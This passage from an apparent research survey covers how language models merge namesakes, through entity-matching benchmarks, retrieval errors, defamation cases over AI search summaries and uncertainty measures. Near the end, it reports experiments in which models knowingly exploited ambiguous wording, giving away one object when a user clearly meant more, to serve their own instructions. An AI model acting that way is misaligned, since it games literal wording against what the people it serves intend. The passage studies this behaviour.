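If the question contains no clue about which person the user means, even a signal computed after the model has processed the context would help little. It would correctly indicate that the model has facts about a Marta Oldenkamp, but it would give the model no reason to ask which one.

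The Karpathy error shows that recognising a person can turn off a model's caution about a fact it lacks. It doesn't show that recognising one person does the same for another with the same name, which the inference also requires. The closest case comes from Bhatia and colleagues, where "Elon Musk" displaced Elon Ganor, but those two men share only a first name. Sedova and colleagues report that models lean towards preferred readings of ambiguous names, but those models had learned both meanings, so there was no reason for them to decline.

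There is also some evidence that models do not favour more famous answers in general. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) includes a test in which models choose between two scientists. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17 percent in those cases and 34 percent in the rest. Abdallah and colleagues had found the opposite for two strong models on general multiple-choice questions, so the effect of fame seems to depend on the task. But scientists with different names can each produce their own familiarity signal, while namesakes may share one.

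Benchmarks tend to avoid asking about shared names without identifying details, which is the case that would settle the matter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) excludes researchers whose names are likely to be shared, because each question needs one clear answer. Li and Shi include people with common names but add each person's role, employer and field to the question. They also give a score of zero to both a reply of "unknown" and a biography of the wrong person, but a test of the inference has to distinguish these two outcomes.

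Li and Shi kept the models' responses and refusal rates, so part of the test may need no new experiments. Researchers could compare obscure people who have a famous namesake with equally obscure people who don't. If the inference is right, models should reply "unknown" less often for the people with famous namesakes and give more biographies of the wrong person. Researchers could then move the identifying details from after the name to before it, to see whether context makes the models reply "unknown" more often again.

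## When models tell two entities apart and when they merge them

When a model gives a biography of the wrong person, it may lack facts about the right person or fail to use the ones it has. A matching test partly avoids this ambiguity by showing the model two mentions and asking whether they refer to the same thing. Models now do well on such tests, but they differ widely in how often they merge separate people, which the overall scores don't show.

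### Building a database out of a model's answers

Hu and colleagues used matching on a very large scale to build GPTKB 2.0, the database from August 2026 in which Munich the city and *Munich* the film have separate numbers. They asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every entity those facts mentioned, and so on outwards. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich". For every object, the procedure has to decide whether the database already contains it:

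1. GPT-5-mini decides whether the object is a name at all. The string "01099" is a postcode in a fact about Dresden but a band in a fact about one of its members.
2. A search finds the five existing entries with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini reads their descriptions and the new fact, then picks one of the entries, "none of the above" or "unsure".
3. If it picks "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new entity, using the fact as a guide.
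4. Another search looks only at entries with exactly the same name and finds the five with the most similar descriptions. GPT-5-mini compares them with the new description.
5. If nothing matches, the entity gets its own number. GPT-5.1 then lists facts about it, with the description included in the request.

Suppose the database already has an entry for Munich, described as the capital of Bavaria. GPT-5-mini should answer "none of the above" for the fact that lists "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Amalric, because a city can't be an actor's notable work. The new description will then be of the 2005 film. A fact that lists Munich among Europe's major cities should go to the existing entry. When GPT-5.1 later gets the name "Munich" with the description of the film, it can list facts about the film and leave out facts about the city, such as the Oktoberfest.

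Step 4 is for names that very many entities share. If a database has 300 entries called "Faculty of Law", a search by name returns five of them more or less arbitrarily, and the right one may not be among them. In a smaller database built without this step, 5 of 100 entities that needed their own entry were wrongly merged into another entity's entry. Of 100 correctly matched entities, 22 also had duplicate entries elsewhere.

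The full run took 70 days and cost about $7,000. It produced 1.59 million entities, about 8 percent of which share a name with at least one other. Hu and colleagues then checked four samples by hand:

| Decision | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Same name, merged | 98 |
| Same name, kept apart | 100 |
| Different names, merged | 91 |
| Different names, kept apart | 95 |

These are good results, but samples of 100 leave some uncertainty. The true accuracy of same-name merges could plausibly be anywhere from 93 to almost 100 percent. Many of those merges were probably easy, since "World War II" rarely refers to anything else. Even an error rate of 2 percent produces 20,000 false merges for every million decisions.

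One of the two false merges involved two Italian noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga. The new fact was that Eleonora Gonzaga had influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. It referred to his mother, who lived from 1493 to 1550, but the procedure matched it to a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. The two women came from the same family and both married rulers. They lived about a century apart, but neither the fact nor the existing description contained a date, so GPT-5-mini would have had to supply the dates from memory.

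A false merge like this can also hide the evidence of the mistake. The entry describes the empress, so the procedure prompts GPT-5.1 for facts about her. Unless a later mention of the duke's mother leads to a separate entry, the procedure never prompts GPT-5.1 about the mother, and what the model has learned about her never reaches the database.

The procedure did worst when it merged things with different names. For example, it wrongly treated GSettings, the interface some Linux programs use to access their settings, as another name for dconf, where those settings are usually stored. It had similar trouble with general concepts, and was right 87 percent of the time when it merged two classes of thing, such as "film" and "movie". Two concepts that constantly appear together may be harder to tell apart than two people with the same name, because there may be no date or birthplace to contradict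 the match.

Sakata and colleagues' measurements of hidden states already made Hu and colleagues' claim that language models have no native representation of entities look too strong. The success of GPTKB 2.0 is further evidence against it. GPT-5.1 is the same network whether it gets the description of the city or the film, so it must have learned the two sets of facts in a form that one sentence can separate. Hu and colleagues didn't examine any hidden states, so their results don't show how the model separates the facts internally.

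### Comparing two records

Banks must check customers against lists of people under sanctions, and the same person may appear on several lists with different spellings. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) turns this task into a test with 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. Two thirds of the labels come from professional analysts. The rest follow automatically from matches the analysts already made. For instance, if two records describe the same politician, the records of that politician holding a particular office also match.

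One pair consists of two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers, home cities and national identity numbers, but a rule-based matching program that OpenSanctions used still gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

The best language models scored nearly 99 percent on F1, compared with 91 percent for the rule-based program. But F1 is a poor guide to conflation here. About 77 percent of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answers "same" would score 87 percent while merging every pair of namesakes in the test. The published error counts make it possible to work out the two kinds of mistake separately:

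| Method | F1 | Different entities merged | Same entity split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 91.3% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 95.2% | 29% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 4% | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same F1 score, but GPT-5 Nano merged different entities about ten times as often. The last column probably overstates how well every method did, because 44 percent of the true matches follow automatically. The column for merged entities doesn't have this problem, since analysts judged every pair of different entities.

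These pairs are also fairly hard, because an automatic filter had already removed records with no obvious resemblance. The remaining ones tend to share a name, a nationality or a sanctions programme. When language models did split one entity into two, it was often because its name appeared in two scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, or because a date was off by one.

The instructions also influenced the results. The standard prompt told models to look for contradictions, to treat missing information as normal and to answer "same" unless they found an explicit conflict. Suppose one record says only that Marta Oldenkamp was born in Ghent, and another says only that Marta Oldenkamp is a glaciologist. These records don't conflict, so a model that follows the prompt should answer "same". The output format had no "unsure" option. The test is therefore good evidence that models can spot contradictions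 between records, but weaker evidence that they can tell when two records contain too little information to show whether they describe the same entity.

### Different names, same colleagues

Language models can also merge two people because they appear in similar contexts. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, encountered this while cleaning a database of 120,323 papers on transport research. Many researchers appeared under more than one version of their name, and Choi wanted to know whether language models could find the versions that automatic rules had missed. The names in each of the 372 doubtful pairs shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors.

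Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet judged every pair independently. They received both names, the journals each person published in, three paper titles for each and the surnames of the shared coauthors, and they could answer "same", "different" or "unsure". The two models gave the same answer for only 157 pairs, and 96 of those answers were "unsure". On the same evidence, Haiku was unsure about 285 pairs and Sonnet about 111.

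Both models answered "same" with at least 80 percent confidence for only seven pairs. Choi's manual review confirmed six, such as Jeff Crandall and Jeff R. Crandall. The seventh pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who are different people. Their given names are clearly different to anyone who knows Korean names, but they had worked with the same research group, and both models apparently gave the shared coauthors more weight than the names.

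One error in seven is too little data to estimate an error rate, but it is a reason to be careful about treating agreement between models as confirmation. Haiku and Sonnet come from the same company and read the same misleading evidence, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The distributional hypothesis would also predict this mistake, since the two researchers appeared in very similar contexts.

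Giving each person an identifier doesn't fully solve the problem either, because works can still be matched to the wrong person. OpenAlex, the catalogue that supplied most of Choi's data, assigns an identifier to every author, but its main record for the name Long Chen combines several researchers, with more than 490 works and more than 120 institutions between them.

### Recognising what the model cannot recall

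In a matching test, the model has both candidates in front of it. When it answers an ordinary question, it has to produce the right one itself, which can be much harder. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, measured the difference in November 2026 with 9,108 academic papers. They gave GPT-4o the title and year of each paper and asked who wrote it. If M is the number of correct names, H the number of invented or wrong names and U the number of missing ones, the recall score is

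M / (M + H + U)

For a paper with three authors, a model that gives two of them and one wrong name scores 2/4, or 0.5.

In the recognition test, GPT-4o picked the authors of each of the same papers from four possible teams. At first, the three wrong teams were random names from the same field. Zhong and colleagues then made the test harder by making each wrong team the true team with one name replaced, either by someone else in the field or by a real collaborator of the paper's first author. The table gives the results for papers with few, moderate and very many citations, with the recognition scores converted back to percentages of correct answers. Guessing would give 25 percent.

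| Citations | Recall score | Random teams | One name swapped | Collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| 65–128 | 5.7% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| More than 4,096 | 64.5% | 100% | 95% | 96% |

GPT-4o could name almost none of the people who wrote rarely cited papers, yet it usually picked out the right team. Zhong and colleagues conclude that it fails mostly because it can't retrieve what it has learned, and much less often because it never learned it. If so, a wrong answer about an obscure person is weak evidence that the model has learned nothing about them.

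The version with a collaborator is the most relevant to conflation because the wrong name belongs to someone from the same research circle. Accuracy for the least-cited papers fell from 84 to 65 percent in this version, so a good part of the original result came from the random teams being implausible. A model could reject a random team because it associates one of the true authors with the subject, without having learned anything about the paper.

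There may also be a flaw in both of the harder versions. Suppose the true authors are A, B and C, and the three wrong options are:

- X, B and C
- A, Y and C
- A, B and Z

The true team shares two names with every other option, while any two wrong teams share only one. Someone who didn't know the paper could therefore find the answer by picking the team that most resembles the rest. This could explain why swapping one name made so little difference compared with random teams. The shortcut works only if each wrong team replaces a name in a different position, and it can't work in the collaborator version for papers with one or two authors. Separate results for those papers would show how much of the 65 percent reflects memory.

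The recall scores may also slightly understate what language models know. The prompt required GPT-4o to list names and didn't allow it to decline. GPT-4o is an old model, and it was not the best of the three that Zhong and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a recall score of 83 percent on the most-cited papers, but its recall was close to zero for papers with two citations or fewer.

### One account from several people's documents

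Assistants that search the web can still merge two people into one, even though they don't need to recall an obscure person's facts from training. The assistant turns the user's question into a search, puts the best-matching pages into the model's prompt and has the model write an answer. If the search collects pages about two people, the model may write about them as one, even when each page is accurate and concerns only one person.

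The question itself can make this more likely. Suppose a concert promoter has heard a rumour about the cellist Marta Oldenkamp and searches for "Marta Oldenkamp dismissed". The cellist has never been dismissed from anything, but the glaciologist has. A very simple search engine might give a page one point for the name and one for mentioning a dismissal:

| Page | Whom it concerns | Name | Dismissal | Score |
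|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report from a university town | The glaciologist | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Concert programme | The cellist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Report on job cuts at an orchestra | Neither woman | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best match is about the wrong woman because, if something never happened to a person, any accurate report of it happening must be about someone else. A model that reads the first two pages together could then combine accurate details and wrongly write that Marta Oldenkamp, a cellist from Ghent, was dismissed from her post.

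Real search engines also match by meaning, so a page about another Belgian cellist who lost a post might rank highly even if the two cellists don't share a full name. The model then has to notice that the names differ, which both Claude models failed to do with the two Kims.

Combining the pages may make the two people even harder to tell apart. The model processes the pages as one continuous text, so anything in the concert programme can influence the hidden state at "Marta Oldenkamp" in the news report that follows. Mentions of cellos before a name usually help identify the person, but here they would point to the wrong one. This plausibly contributes to merged answers, though the effect would have to be measured.

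In 2024, Yoonsang Lee and colleagues published *AmbigDocs*, a test that uses Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to find documents about different entities with the same name. Given several such documents and a question, the models of the time often did not make clear which entity an answer was about, or attributed one entity's facts to another. Those models are far out of date, so the results are better evidence of the kind of error than of how often it happens now.

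One possible remedy, suggested by Hu and colleagues' procedure, is for an assistant to sort the pages by the person they concern, then write a separate account of each person. This would help with the concert promoter's question, because a cellist and a glaciologist are easy to tell apart once the model compares them directly. It would help less with the two Eleonora Gonzagas, because the documents may not contain the detail that separates them.

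### Two cases that reached the courts

Merging two people's histories can do serious harm when one of them has a criminal record. In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that Google's AI Overview, the summary that often appears above its search results, had described him as a sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation had confronted him with the summary and cancelled a concert. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac says in his statement of claim that the cancellation followed complaints from community members, according to the National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026).

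MacIsaac sued Google for 1.5 million dollars in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026. He alleged that the summary falsely described him as having several convictions and being on the national sex offender registry. The Canadian broadcaster CKOM reported that in interviews he traced this information to articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. Google had said in December 2025 that it uses such errors to improve its summaries. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reported that the suit ended on 29 July 2026 with a notice of discontinuance that gave no reason. No court tested any of the claims, including MacIsaac's explanation of the mix-up.

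*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026), by the lawyer Clemens Pfitzer, describes a German case in which Google's AI Mode, which writes its own answers to searches, confused two former university professors. On 28 August 2026, one of them, a doctor who had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital until June, heard from a colleague about the result of a Google search for his name and the word "Freistellung" (release from one's duties). AI Mode had written that he had been released from his duties, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment cases. All of this concerned the other professor.

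The same day, the doctor asked Google to delete the answer, but Google declined. A lawyer's formal warning on 15 September also failed. On 24 September, the regional court in Aachen issued an interim injunction that barred Google from publishing three versions of the text. The doctor had supported his account with a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal case concerned someone else. An interim injunction is a fast, provisional remedy that requires less proof than a full trial.

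The Aachen court relied on a 28 May ruling by a Munich regional court about false AI summaries of companies (LG München I, 2026). The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own content and held Google directly liable for them, whereas a list of search results mostly points to what others have written. According to the English translation of the judgment, other summaries, for searches on a plaintiff's name and "scam", had expressly warned readers not to confuse that plaintiff with something dubious, so the system could evidently make the distinction in some answers.

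The Aachen judges wrote that Google would have found the statements to be false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This resembles the gap between recall and recognition, where a model does better once someone presents the right alternative. But a model may also agree with an objection only because the user made it, so its agreement would not prove that it could tell the two professors apart.

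Neither case shows how often search assistants merge people. A merged answer leads to a court case only if it harms someone who finds out about it and can afford to sue. Harmless mix-ups, such as giving a cellist the wrong birthplace, leave no court record. Estimating the rate would require a large sample of ordinary searches for people with known namesakes, with each search repeated several times because the answers vary.

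The cause is also unclear in these cases. The search may have returned pages about the wrong man, the model may have misread pages that clearly identified him, or it may have added an association from training. Pfitzer names neither professor, so it isn't clear whether they share a name or only a profession and a similar career. With a copy of the retrieved pages, researchers could narrow down the cause by giving the model one page at a time and asking who it is about. If the model identified each man correctly but still merged them when writing from all the pages, the error would come from combining the pages. If it failed on a single page, researchers could check whether a careful human reader would do better.

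## Doubt about which one is meant and doubt about the facts

A search assistant that has mistaken two professors for one person may sound as confident as one that has identified the right man. Researchers have tried to measure a model's doubt from its answers, which could warn of such mistakes. A single score for total doubt isn't very useful, because when the assistant is unsure which person the user means, it should ask, but when it is unsure of the facts, it should search or admit that it doesn't know.

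### Splitting doubt into two parts

Let x be the question, Y the model's answer and C the intended reading, such as which of two namesakes the user means. The entropy formula used earlier for ambiguous names also measures how spread out the answers are, and this total splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + H(Y | C, x)

The middle term, called mutual information, measures doubt about which reading is meant. It is the average amount by which specifying the reading reduces the total doubt. The last term measures doubt about the facts, which is the average doubt that remains once the reading is specified. With base-2 logarithms, doubt is measured in bits, and one bit is the doubt in a fair coin toss.

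Suppose a user gives a name and asks, "Where was this person educated?" In the first case, two people share the name, the user is equally likely to mean either, and the model has learned that one studied in Delft and the other in Brussels. In the second, only one person has the name, and the model assigns equal probability to two answers. In the third, two people share the name, but the model has merged them into one person who studied in Delft.

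| Case | Answers | Total doubt | About the reading | About the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two namesakes, both schools known | Delft 50%, Brussels 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One obscure person, two guesses | Delft 50%, Brussels 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two people merged into one | Delft 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two cases produce the same answers in the same proportions, so the answers alone can't show which kind of doubt the model has. Both kinds can also occur together. If the model assigns all its probability to Delft for one namesake but splits it evenly between Brussels and Antwerp for the other, the total uncertainty is 1.5 bits, with 1 bit about which namesake is meant and 0.5 about where that person studied.

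A less complete merger could produce a misleading split. Suppose the model has merged the two people but still associates both schools with the merged person. This case then looks like the second one, with 1 bit of doubt about the facts. A system that relied on the split would search for more information about one person when it should ask which of the two the user means.

### Why complete conflation leaves no doubt to measure

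The third row of the table would look the same for someone with a unique name whose education the model knows perfectly. Any score calculated from the answers' probabilities must be the same in both cases, so no measure of output uncertainty can detect a complete conflation.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a more general result. They define a model's lack of knowledge as the divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's own. If there are K possible answers, the model must give at least one of them a probability of 1/K or less. If that answer is always the right one, the divergence is at least log K. If the true distribution matches the model's, the divergence is zero. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no calculation on the output can distinguish them.

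Confidence is still informative on average when each question has one right answer. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.5, using natural logarithms, and it gives one answer a probability of at least 99 percent on 80 percent of questions. Each confident mistake has a loss of at least 4.6, so at most 14 percent of the confident answers can be wrong. This argument follows a theorem by Tomov and colleagues. But the limit applies to the questions as a whole, so the mistakes could include every confident answer about a lesser-known namesake.

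These limits apply to outputs. In the invented case of the two Marta Oldenkamps, the model gave both women the same birthplace, although its hidden states for them differed. A probe could detect that kind of conflation, but not one where the hidden states have merged too.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

The best-known way to estimate total doubt is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy across the groups. It treats "Delft" and "She studied in Delft" as one answer, so differences in wording don't count as doubt. If five of ten answers name Delft and five name Brussels, the semantic entropy is 1 bit.

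Semantic entropy estimates only the left side of the equation, and it can underestimate that side when the model defaults to one reading. For example, a model that has learned about both namesakes but always answers about the famous one has a semantic entropy of zero.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how much this matters. It used 539 sets of three related questions: a clear question with one right answer, a clear question with several, and a version so vague that no reading was more likely than another. Five models answered them, and 16 methods scored the models' uncertainty. The table shows how well three of the methods picked out the answers that a system should reject, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

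| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The scores fell for opposite reasons. When a question had several right answers, the models spread probability over them, which made good answers look doubtful. When a question was vague, the models usually answered according to the same reading each time, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. They almost never produced a clarifying question. The five models are old, but a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same kind of decline.

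The second term of the equation also doesn't always measure ignorance, because a question can have several right answers. Asked to name one princess in *Frozen*, a model might answer "Elsa" two thirds of the time and "Anna" one third. The question has only one reading, so the equation counts the resulting 0.92 bits as doubt about the facts, even though the model may know both princesses. Tomov and colleagues measured how often semantic entropy correctly identified which of two questions a model knew less about. The rate was 73 to 91 percent for questions with one right answer, but only 52 to 67 percent on two sets that included questions with several right answers, where guessing would give 50 percent.

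*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and uncertainty measure tested. However, the method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Comparing clarified questions

To estimate the two parts separately, a system has to vary the reading. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, do this in three steps:

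1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "the glaciologist" and "the cellist".
2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times, and the system groups the answers by meaning.
3. The system calculates the entropy of all the answers together and subtracts the average entropy of the answers to each clarified question.

If every answer about the glaciologist is Delft and every answer about the cellist is Brussels, the entropy is 1 bit for all the answers together and zero for each clarified question. The difference, 1 bit, measures doubt about which person is meant. It is still 1 bit if the model always answers the original question with Delft, because one of the clarified questions is about the cellist.

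In the original experiment, GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions, some of them ambiguous. Hou and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen ambiguous question scored higher than a randomly chosen clear one. This happened 55 percent of the time with semantic entropy, barely better than guessing, 72 percent with clarifications written by GPT-4, and 90 percent with the dataset's own clarifications. The last result suggests that the main difficulty is coming up with the right readings.

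More recent models have not clearly solved this problem. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions from the same source and again got 72 percent. The two experiments used different samples and settings, so the comparison is only rough.

Nahum and colleagues argue that the system should compare the readings rather than the answers. If each reading has its own definite answer, the answers add no information, because I(Y; C | x) equals H(C | x), the entropy of the readings. If the model gives the same answer for every reading, I(Y; C | x) is zero no matter how ambiguous the question is.

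The second result matters for namesakes. Suppose a model lists the glaciologist and the cellist as possible readings but wrongly says that both studied in Delft. Comparing answers gives zero bits of doubt about which woman is meant, while comparing readings gives 1 bit if both are equally likely. If the two women really did study in the same city, the ambiguity is harmless for this question but could matter for the next one. If the model has completely conflated the two women, it lists only one and both methods give zero.

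Averaged over three datasets, comparing readings identified ambiguous questions at a rate of 63 percent, against 61 percent for comparing answers. It also used between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens. The saving in tokens seems a stronger argument for it than the small gain in accuracy, especially as comparing answers did marginally better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the factual questions.

The experiments also showed that a model's knowledge affects the answer-based estimate of ambiguity. When a smaller Claude model answered the same clarified questions, the rate fell by up to 4.2 points. The questions were just as ambiguous as before, so the decline must have come from the answers.

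Tang and colleagues try to find out which readings of a question a particular model can answer. They prompt the model to list plausible answers and write a clarified question for each. An answer stays on the list if the model gives it often enough in response to its clarified question. The system then abstains if the list is empty, answers if one item remains, and asks for clarification if there are several.

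On 100 carefully checked questions, asking GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers recovered its known answers better (F1 score of 68) than sampling it 50 times (62). The small Qwen3-4B did worse when asked for a list, scoring 23 against 33 with sampling. A strong model may therefore have access to readings it rarely uses when answering normally.

A model that has merged two people into one would pass the consistency check, because it would name Delft every time. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors are hard to distinguish from knowledge using outputs alone. Under their rule, a model that has learned about only one Marta Oldenkamp would also answer without asking. That is reasonable given what the model has learned, but it doesn't help a user who means the other woman.

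### Signs of ambiguity in hidden states

Probes seem to detect ambiguous questions much more accurately than these methods do. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, averaged the hidden states over each question's tokens and trained a linear probe to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. Across two datasets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes were right 91 to 97 percent of the time. A few entries in the hidden state, sometimes just one, carried most of the signal, and some of them mattered on both datasets.

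Pushing on these entries made the models more likely to decline ambiguous questions that they had previously answered, which suggests that the entries can influence behaviour. But the researchers found the direction of the push by comparing ambiguous questions that a model had declined with clear ones, so that direction may represent declining as much as ambiguity.

The probes may also be detecting the wording. The ambiguous questions lacked details such as a time or place, while the clear ones had enough, so a probe could do well just by detecting such details. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, found a similar linear separation for medical questions, whose strength varied by layer. A language model had written the vague versions by removing details, replacing specific terms or adding mild contradictions. Only the vague questions had been rewritten this way, so the probe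 could have learned to detect the style of the rewriting.

A missing detail in a question is a poor sign that a name is shared. "Where was Marta Oldenkamp educated?" reads the same whether one woman has that name or two, so the model can detect the ambiguity only from what it has learned about them. A better test would compare questions that differ only in the name, using one name that the model associates with a single person and another that it associates with several. If a probe could still distinguish the questions when the names were equally famous, wording or familiarity alone could not explain the result.

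Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, controlled the ambiguity by inventing words and training small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories. Some invented words replaced two unrelated words, so "structalade" could mean "structure" or "marmalade". Others replaced two similar words and worked like a general term, so "papango" covered both "mango" and "papaya". In the version used to test hidden states, they replaced only half the occurrences of the original words.

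The researchers then compared a neutral sentence about "another structalade" with one that also mentioned "the other marmalade". In the middle layers, the hidden state at the end of the second sentence moved towards that of a sentence about marmalade. For words like "papango", it hardly moved. Regneri and colleagues conclude that the models resolve ambiguous words but leave general terms unspecific.

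That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The second sentence contains the word "marmalade", which could shift the hidden state at the end even if the model didn't infer what "structalade" meant. As the researchers acknowledge, "mango" and "papaya" may also be so similar to "papango" that any shift is too small to detect. Two cellists with the same name could be hard to distinguish for the same reason, although the experiment had no examples involving people.

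Replacing every occurrence of the original words shrank the vocabulary, which made the text easier to predict overall. Passages containing the ambiguous words were still harder to predict than others. A model's overall accuracy can therefore improve while it does worse on the words that have acquired two meanings.

### Using an ambiguity without mentioning it

A model's behaviour can also show that it has access to a second reading. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with a user's requests. The user asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. Yet when asked directly, it always correctly predicted that the user wanted more than one.

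The model evidently had access to both readings and often acted on the less likely one when that suited its instructions. In another test, models had to apply tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can give different results depending on how the terms are grouped. The researchers swapped the tax rates to see whether a model would change its reading to keep the bill low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B exploited this ambiguity more than the other models.

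The results show that a direct answer is weak evidence that a model has only one reading available. Training may reward a model for answering even when it has several. These are older models, and the ambiguities concern grammar and quantity, so the results don't show that models can recognise when two people share a name.

When Su and Cardie added retrieved passages to their questions, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. The passages didn't generally help the models recognise ambiguous questions, and some models got worse at it. The models seem to have taken the passages mainly as a sign that the question had an answer, which is a particular problem when the passages describe two people with the same name.

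## Training models to ask, abstain or say they cannot tell

Su and Cardie suspect that the models they tested rarely mentioned ambiguity because training rewards responses that human raters find useful, and asking a question seldom earns that reward. They didn't test this explanation, but the usual way of scoring answers would also discourage models from mentioning ambiguity.

### What a question is worth

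Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 0, it should always guess.

Now let the model ask a clarifying question that costs c points and leads to a right answer. Asking is worth 1 − c, which beats answering whenever

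p < 1 − c/(1 + λ)

The table applies this to a question about Marta Oldenkamp when the user is equally likely to mean either woman. The first column sets λ = 1 and c = 0.2. The second uses ordinary grading, which gives 1 point for the expected answer and 0 for anything else:

| Response | Penalty for errors, small cost for questions | Ordinary grading |
|---|---|---|
| Answer about one of the women | 0 | 0.5 |
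| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Ask which one | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the model should ask even if it is 89 percent sure which woman the user means, while under the second it should never ask.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers mostly optimise models for tests of the second kind. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each test state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is the first rule with λ chosen to match the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the second, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

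This proposal deals with missing knowledge better than with ambiguity. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this case, because the mistake depends on what the user meant, which isn't in the prompt. Their scoring rule also gives a model no points for asking a useful question. To reward asking, a benchmark would have to let the user reply and then score the final answer.

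A question is also worth little if the model can't use the reply. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), conditions are ideal for asking when a direct answer would be wrong, the user can answer the question, the model needs that reply, and the model has the facts to answer after receiving it. In the paper's experiments, direct answers were often wrong, but the models often lacked the facts too, so abstaining would have been better. In the example above, if the model were right only half the time after the user's reply, asking and then answering would be worth −0.2.

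A model that has merged the two women gives its answer a probability close to 1. By that estimate, its expected score is about 1 point for answering and only 0.8 for asking, so even a well-designed scoring rule favors answering.

### Learning from later turns

One way to teach a model to ask clarifying questions is to fine-tune it on good examples. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write 8,800 such examples. For each one, GPT-4 received a question with several possible answers and wrote a clarifying question to distinguish between them. The possible answers came from people who had marked the original question as ambiguous in half of the examples, and from repeatedly sampling Llama 2 in the rest.

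The second stage of training judged each clarifying question by the answers it led to. For every accepted answer to the original question, a simulated user who wanted that answer replied to the clarifying question, and a model then tried to answer the original question. The best clarifying question led to the right answer for the most users. If a direct answer satisfied just as many users, it ranked higher, which discouraged needless questions.

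The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3 8B. The last row is a version that could choose between asking and answering, while the three above it always asked:

| Training | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Examples, then a standard reward for single replies | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
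| Examples, then simulated later turns | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Simulated later turns, free to ask or answer | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The simulated turns helped, unlike the standard reward. But clear questions, which have nothing to disambiguate, gained almost as much as ambiguous ones (11.7 points against 12.5). In the evaluation, GPT-4 played the user and was given the answer the user wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained this answer, but the remaining replies could still have included hints, which may also explain part of the improvement on ambiguous questions.

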